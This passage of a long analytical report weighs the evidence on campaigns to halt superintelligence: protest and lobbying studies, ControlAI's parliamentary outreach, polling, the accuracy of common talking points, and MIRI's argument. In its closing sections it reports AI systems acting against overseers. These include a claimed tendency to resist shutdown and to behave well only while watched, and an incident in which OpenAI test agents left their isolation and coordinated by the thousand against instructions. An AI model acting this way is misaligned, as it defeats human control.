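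Brexit is a closer parallel for public attention. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues studied People's Vote, which wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union. In July 2019 the campaign randomly assigned 119,362 supporters, all in constituencies whose MP had not backed the idea, to groups and emailed most of them a request to write to their MP. Of those emailed, 3.4 per cent wrote, compared with 0.1 per cent of those who were not. That produced an extra 3,344 emails to 346 MPs, about ten each. Stressing urgency in the request made no difference.

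The experiment showed that a campaign can get its supporters to write to MPs about a bitterly contested issue simply by asking them, but it did not measure how the MPs voted. Parliament had rejected a second referendum by 12 votes in April 2019, and Britain left the EU in January 2020 without one.

### Marches

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to study the effects of rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement. Rain kept people at home in some places and not in others, for reasons unrelated to local politics, so it changed the size of the rallies almost at random. Where the day was dry and the rallies were larger, the movement was stronger afterwards, more people voted Republican in the 2010 midterm elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester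 brought the Republicans well over one extra vote, so the rallies won people over as well as displaying existing support.

This is the most encouraging protest research for AI campaigners, because it connects turnout to votes in Congress. But the Tea Party rallied in hundreds of places at once, so many representatives had a crowd in their own district. AI marches have mostly taken place in London and San Francisco, and MIRI's conditional march would gather everyone in Washington. If the Tea Party's rallies worked by building local groups, a hundred people outside a representative's district office might do more than the same hundred in a distant capital. Tea Party supporters also had a party to vote for, while AI campaigners have tried to stay bipartisan, which makes it harder for voters who care about superintelligence to reward or punish anyone at the polls.

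In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Where protesters started violence, newspapers and politicians turned from civil rights to crime and disorder. Using rainfall again, Wasow estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

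In Wasow's data, peaceful protesters had the most influence when police or local mobs attacked them, because the attacks drew reporters and sympathy. A permitted march past an AI company's office is unlikely to provoke such an attack. AI protesters are better off without one, but they have to find another way to get attention.

### Blockades and the radical flank

Stop AI gets attention by breaking the law. After the group formed in 2024, its members began blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025, while some members were on trial, the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event.

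Sociologists have long argued over whether a movement's radical flank, its more extreme part, helps the moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants who read about a group with radical tactics, such as property destruction, gave more support to a moderate group in the same movement because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

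Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from real protests in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group.

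On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI or ControlAI. They are less likely to help Stop AI itself, because Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in 2020 experiments that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the people who used them. The benefit to moderates also depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. People in Britain had known Friends of the Earth for fifty years, but few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI.

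In late 2025 one of Stop AI's leaders said that a co-founder had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Fearing that he might attack OpenAI, Stop AI warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and he was still missing in July 2026. Although Stop AI is committed to non-violence and had raised the alarm, news coverage presented it as a possible source of violence.

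Wasow studied real elections and found a large backlash against violence. The Simpson experiments might seem to suggest that violence by a fringe would help everyone else, but they measured what people said about unfamiliar groups just after reading about them. Campaigners have better reasons than either study for rejecting violence. Attacking people is wrong, and campaigners say they want to save everyone's lives, including those of people who work at AI companies. A halt would also need governments to pass laws and enforce them for years, so its supporters have little to gain from frightening officials. And one attacker can damage groups that had nothing to do with the attack, as PauseAI found after the firebombing of Altman's house.

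### The record on AI

ControlAI has the most detailed record of any group that wants a ban. The fullest assessment of its British work is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They disclose the connection and say that ControlAI commented on a draft.

By 5 May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed the group's statement, 93 at Westminster (about half of them in the Commons) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff, who started with no contacts in Parliament, had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. This was fast compared with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza uses for comparison, which took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians on a subject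 they already knew well.

ControlAI's supporters in Britain also sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails may have helped to secure some of the meetings, but on these figures the staff did most of the persuading.

There was no control group, so nobody can say how many of these lawmakers would have signed anyway. A politician who agrees to discuss extinction risk with a campaigner is probably more open to the idea than one who declines. The veterans' advocate in the study by Camp and colleagues met nearly all the legislators assigned to him. Without the study's control group, he might have taken credit for every bill they later co-sponsored.

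Signing the British statement also commits a lawmaker to less than ControlAI wants. The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it does not mention a ban. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI says it deliberately set out to raise awareness and build a coalition first, then moved on to the case for a prohibition. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the group's Canadian statement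 does ask for a prohibition and calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime to enforce it.

Some of the signatories have gone further. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. Sobel's later bill to ban superintelligence is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. ControlAI can fairly claim to have brought the subject before Parliament, but it has not yet changed British law.

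ControlAI has had less time and fewer people in the US. It advertises over 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff", while lgonza counts 18 members in about nine months, along with staff at more than 90 offices.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law succeeded. From 2005 about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand the law, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it, and most politicians already accepted that the climate was warming. No experiment tested how much the campaign contributed to the law's passage.

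PauseAI's results are harder to measure. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter it had organised, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. Its US branch also asked supporters to oppose a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but state governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups had opposed it too, and given the margin, PauseAI's emails are very unlikely to have been decisive.

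ControlAI's count of messages predates the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it can't show whether either event made more people write. In Britain, Ahmed still put the number of supporters at "more than 125" on 30 July 2026, almost the same as in May, though that count may have been out of date. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the attack did more than any campaign to prompt the bill. Legislators who had already been briefed may still have been quicker to see why the attack mattered.

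### Money on the other side

AI companies and their investors have far more to spend on politics than campaigners do. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterm elections by the end of that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who prefer a single, light set of national rules to separate state laws. Meta funded its own committees for state races.

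In Britain, lgonza found records of 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But ministers largely decide which bills get time in the Commons, so 125 signatures from people outside the government have limited effect.

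AI companies do not all want the same thing from legislators. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. On 9 September, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, OpenAI urged congressional offices to act as part of its push for mandatory national safety requirements. It also said it would work towards global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Some of the industry's money may therefore help campaigners who want binding rules, but it is unlikely to fund a ban on superintelligence, which several of these companies are trying to build.

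## Are the standard talking points accurate, and do they persuade?

Campaigners who meet legislators tend to repeat the same few claims. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a printout for citizens to use in half-hour meetings, collects many of them, along with one-line comparisons such as "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly." Most of the claims have a real source, but the source often supports only a weaker claim.

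### "Experts put the risk at about 10%"

The figure comes mainly from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The aeroplane comparison became popular in March 2023, when Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of a New York Times essay to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 per cent chance of a crash. They were relying on AI Impacts' 2022 survey of more than 700 researchers. But AI Impacts had asked different people different versions of the question, and only 162 answered the version whose median answer was 10 per cent.

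The next survey showed that wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the inconsistency suggests that the answers are rough guesses.

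The results of the latest survey round are closer to the slogan. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

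Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in that round replied, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the same concern about the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else. But even an unbiased sample can make bad forecasts, and AI Impacts itself calls the numbers rough estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

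The cheat sheet understates how much experts disagree. It advises campaigners to reply that experts differ only on the size and timing of the risk, and that "Even the floor is 10%." About half of the researchers in the latest survey gave a figure below 10 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

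Some other alarming percentages are for disasters that could fall far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert sees a 62 per cent chance by 2050 of a major AI disaster, for which fifty deaths would be enough.

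The aeroplane comparison is fair in that most people would have no say in whether to board. It is also misleading, because airlines know their crash rates from millions of flights, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Not all researchers react to their own estimates as a passenger would. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent in the latest round chose slower, 34 per cent faster and 29 per cent the current speed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers in a more recent Cybernews survey, from October 2026, wanted to slow the most advanced systems, but that is a very small sample.

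Campaigners can still use the survey to argue for a halt, as long as they don't imply that most of the researchers support one. They could accurately say, "In a survey at the end of 2024, half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10 per cent or more."

### "The companies' own leaders warn of extinction"

Several leaders of AI companies have warned that AI could be catastrophic, though campaigners often leave out the dates when quoting them. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The cheat sheet quotes Musk calling AI "far more dangerous than nukes", which he said in March 2018, five years before he founded the AI company xAI. It also credits Amodei with a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe". He gave that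 range in a 2023 podcast, and it included people misusing AI as well as AI escaping control. The best evidence that AI company leaders see a risk of extinction is still the one-sentence statement of May 2023, because it mentions extinction and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it.

In September 2026 the same people were more specific about the near future and said less about extinction. Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Common Dreams quotes at length, lists loss of control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also endorsed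 the essay. Campaigners can quote all of this as a warning about losing control of AI.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some cynics think the biggest companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out. The cheat sheet's reply is that executives who cared about investment would play down the risks. That reply is weak, because an executive who says a product might overpower humanity is also saying that it is extremely powerful. Campaigners do better to cite people who lost money by speaking out.

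### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the post, in which he also said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

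Jacob Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) credited him with three years at Anthropic alone, but he had been there for four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and he left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said that "the risk from present models is low". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes this qualification, but campaigners could easily leave it out. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more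 senior employees were generally more concerned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These warnings cover different periods. Coxon meant roughly 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article turned Hubinger's estimate into a risk of extinction "this decade", which cut his ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more estimates, but averaging them would be misleading. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there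 was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has since published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. It found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, with too many from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People who think the risk is trivial rarely join a safety team or resign in protest. So the interviews and posts show that some well-placed people are sincerely afraid, but not that most of their colleagues are. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they did not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to sign it.

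Insiders are most useful when they describe what they are in a position to know. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so legislators should give more weight to his statement that it doesn't than to his 10 per cent estimate. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about what the pressure to win would make companies do later. He gave up his shares, so it is hard to call him insincere, but his forecast could still be wrong.

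### "Most people support a ban"

The most quoted poll comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed 2,000 US adults just before it published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It found 64 per cent support for the statement's position and 5 per cent for the status quo, figures that Zvi and others repeated. Since then, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress has asked about the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The research firm Public First has asked about a pause, in a poll for Politico that The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

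| Pollster | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% wanted no development until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing a bill to pause advanced AI until there are safety rules and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
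| Public First for Politico | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pausing because AI is already advanced enough, or developing more powerful AI for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

The Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would allow it once it was safe. Its 5 per cent leaves out anyone who wants fast development with a few rules. Both numbers are real, but comparing them makes opposition to a halt look smaller than it is.

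Support was 20 points lower in the Politico poll than in the Data for Progress poll, although Public First did its interviews after Coxon's resignation, when people had more reason to worry. This is probably partly because Public First gave people an argument for carrying on. It also asked about more powerful AI in general, whereas the bill provides for safety rules and refers specifically to superintelligence. The headline finding of another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It is therefore defensible to say that most Americans support banning superintelligence until it is safe, but the Politico figures don't support the claim that most want to pause AI.

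Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 45 and 51 per cent of people in the six countries wanted a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Party differences were larger in the US. Trump's 2024 voters split 44 to 40 in favour of a pause, compared with 58 to 28 on the left. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the US must not fall behind other countries on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Data for Progress found 63 per cent of Republicans in favour of the Sanders bill, but its question did not mention foreign competition, which a Republican legislator will hear about before voting.

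### How much do voters care?

80,000 Hours says politicians can ignore the majority on AI because people attach little importance to the issue, which pollsters call low salience.

The polls contain some signs that support is shallow. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw that risk and still did not choose a pause. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points to a similar gap in an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults. In that survey, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, while 85 per cent of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are compatible, but few people who seriously expected an industry to kill them would use its products every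 day.

People's actions are better evidence of how much an issue matters to them than their answers to pollsters. If 48 per cent of American adults want a pause, that is nearly 130 million people. By June 2026, ControlAI's US supporters had sent 195,000 messages, about one for every 650 people who want a pause. If a campaign got one in a hundred of those people to write, it would produce more than six times as many messages without persuading anyone new.

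### "97% of Americans agree AI needs rules"

This figure comes from a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on technology and national security. Almost all respondents wanted AI safety and security rules, though they disagreed about who should write them. The result is a good answer to a legislator who thinks voters want no regulation, but it isn't evidence that voters want a halt, since OpenAI also supports mandatory safety rules.

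In the same survey, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This is a better result for advocates of pacing to quote, because the people who chose the rules accepted that AI might develop more slowly.

### "AI is less regulated than a food truck"

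Casar used this line, without a source, when he and Sanders announced their bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The cheat sheet has a similar one: "A restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer."

The restaurant version is almost certainly false. A large AI company must obey laws on employment, copyright, fraud, privacy and hacking, among others. California also has transparency rules for the leading developers, and in September 2026 its governor signed more bills setting up independent checks on AI systems and a register of AI auditors. The European Union requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

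The food truck line is accurate about permission. A food truck normally needs a permit and a health inspection before it can sell a sandwich, while no US federal law requires a company to pass a safety test before it releases a frontier model. Campaigners could say this instead of Casar's version, because it is as easy to remember and a sceptical staff member can check it.

### Which messages change people's minds?

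Campaigners can't learn much about persuasion from their own audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event began, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. A speaker who persuades an audience like this may still fail with people who have never thought about the subject.

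ControlAI's experience with legislators is a little more informative. According to the cheat sheet, early advisers told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but about one in three of the lawmakers it briefed later took a public stance. The advisers were clearly wrong. But ControlAI did not give a random half of the lawmakers a milder message, so it can't tell whether the word helped, made no difference, or put some of them off signing.

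Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three randomised survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They tested the common objection that campaigns about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading false information and treating people unfairly. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

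This is strong evidence against the objection as it applies to ordinary readers. Discussion of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in a legislature, where a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on discrimination. The experiments also measured people's worries just after they read a few headlines, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect.

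AI researchers have similar priorities to the public. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. Campaigners should therefore expect to meet experts who accept that extinction is possible but would rather discuss other risks.

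### What happens if the forecasts fail?

Strong claims can damage campaigners' credibility later. Zvi argues that this happened with the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed, which he now considers a mistake. In his view, opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who did not want a pause in 2023.

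A decade without extinction wouldn't disprove Hubinger's forecast, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction leaves a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen. But many people who hear the forecast will remember only that somebody said AI would kill everyone. Coxon's claim is easier to discredit because it gives a date that most of his readers will live to see if he is wrong, so campaigners who repeat it should keep the word "could".

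Events can also restore lost credibility. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg judged that people who predict an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the Hugging Face attack. They regained attention because something they had warned about, AI agents acting together against their makers' instructions, had happened in public. Smaller predictions of this kind are worth making because people can check them while there is still time to act. Amodei's warning about a botnet is one, and it should be clear by September 2027 whether he was roughly right.

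A warning that prevents a disaster will also look wrong afterwards. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article list the Y2K bug, a fault that people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, among the disasters that never came because people adjusted and fixed the problem. That example helps campaigners at least as much as the optimists, because programmers spent years fixing the bug after others had warned them about it.

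## Why stop until alignment is solved?

A legislator can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still prefer safety tests, licences or a slower pace to a halt. Advocates of a halt have to explain why those milder measures would fail. MIRI's *The Problem* is one of the fullest explanations, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a book-length version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has five premises:

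1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed before long.
2. Present methods do not give developers reliable control over what such a system would pursue.
3. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goals, people could not undo the failure.
4. Developers cannot confirm that they have succeeded by testing weaker systems.
5. Competition keeps any one developer from stopping alone.

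They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere until somebody has solved alignment.

The case against milder measures rests mainly on the premises about recovery and testing. If people could recover from a failure, developers could build a superintelligence, see what went wrong and fix it, as engineers do with most machines. If tests on weaker systems were reliable, a regulator could require them and let companies continue development.

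MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence would kill everyone if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI thinks people could in principle use other techniques to build a superintelligence they control, but says that learning how could easily take several generations of researchers.

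### What can a weaker version leave out?

People can support a halt without sharing MIRI's confidence. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. This version of the argument requires only that nobody can show that present methods of control will work. MIRI draws a comparison with an engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold, and who should keep vehicles off it without waiting for proof that it will collapse.

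The weaker version is easier to defend, but it makes the downsides of delay matter more. If extinction were 90 per cent likely, hardly any benefit could justify going ahead. If it were 10 per cent likely, a legislator would have to ask what people would lose by waiting and whether waiting would reduce the risk.

Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help to prevent mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful systems and dangerous shifts in the balance of power between countries. Someone who wants a halt only for these reasons doesn't need the premises about control and testing. But they would have no reason to lift it once alignment was solved, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still take everyone's job or serve a dictator.

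Even OpenAI's leaders now doubt that alignment would be enough. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). They did not ask for a halt, but they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

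Every version of the case for halting until alignment is solved needs the premise that a failure would be permanent. If a failure could be reversed, trial and error would be the obvious way to solve alignment.

### Are companies on the way to superintelligence?

Few dispute that the companies intend to build superintelligence, so the argument is about whether they can. MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. MIRI also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can give a system ten times more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to being able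 to beat any human player.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. AI can't practice running a company or doing original science this way. MIRI's best reply is that AI has overtaken people at many different tasks soon after becoming competitive with them, and that it would be odd for this to stop at the remaining ones.

Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction near zero, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text, however large, lacks a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well in it. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but through other methods.

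If LeCun is right, superintelligence is further away than MIRI fears, but the premise does not depend on language models. A company that wants superintelligence will switch to a better method when somebody finds one. His view also makes today's evidence about alignment less informative, because whether alignment methods succeed or fail on language models, the results might not apply to the systems that replace them.

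Recent results also make it harder to treat these systems as mere text predictors. In October Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation, in some cases at least ten times better than published ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that the model proposed each design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again without human help. LeCun could fairly answer that most research has no automated evaluator, but much of AI research does, because developers can measure whether a new training method produces a more capable model. Recursive self-improvement depends on that kind of research.

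The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks, in slides with the same title, that "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

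The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without aligning them. How fast AI spreads matters less to the case for a halt than it might seem, because even if hospitals and law firms take decades to reorganise around AI, an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training it.

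Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are describing the median outcome, that they can't be certain of it, and that they haven't tried to assign probabilities to the alternatives. They could be right about the most likely future, and there could still be a 10 per cent chance of a much worse one. Their essay is therefore a serious objection to MIRI's 90 per cent figure, but on its own it doesn't defeat the weaker version of the argument.

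### Do developers control what their systems pursue?

Engineers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, so they cannot write in a goal. Nobody can predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation by reading the billions of numbers that training adjusts. MIRI divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the extreme. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal, which MIRI considers the more basic problem.

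MIRI's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition only until junk food appeared. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for the goals their developers intended. A stand-in might work well until the system became capable enough to find ways of satisfying it that didn't serve the intended goal.

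A wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Stockfish, a chess program, takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would likewise act against people who tried to switch it off or retrain it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody interferes.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with evolution is that AI developers inspect their models, change the training and try again the next day, which natural selection couldn't do with brains. Chatbots also do what their users ask most of the time. MIRI answers that training rewards behaviour developers can observe, so a system with the wrong goals could behave well while it was being watched. That is possible, but it also means that good behaviour can never be strong evidence against MIRI's view. Bad behaviour is more informative, and OpenAI had a striking case of it in July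 2026.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but let them install software from an internal store.

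On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in the store, and other agents found it. The research nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

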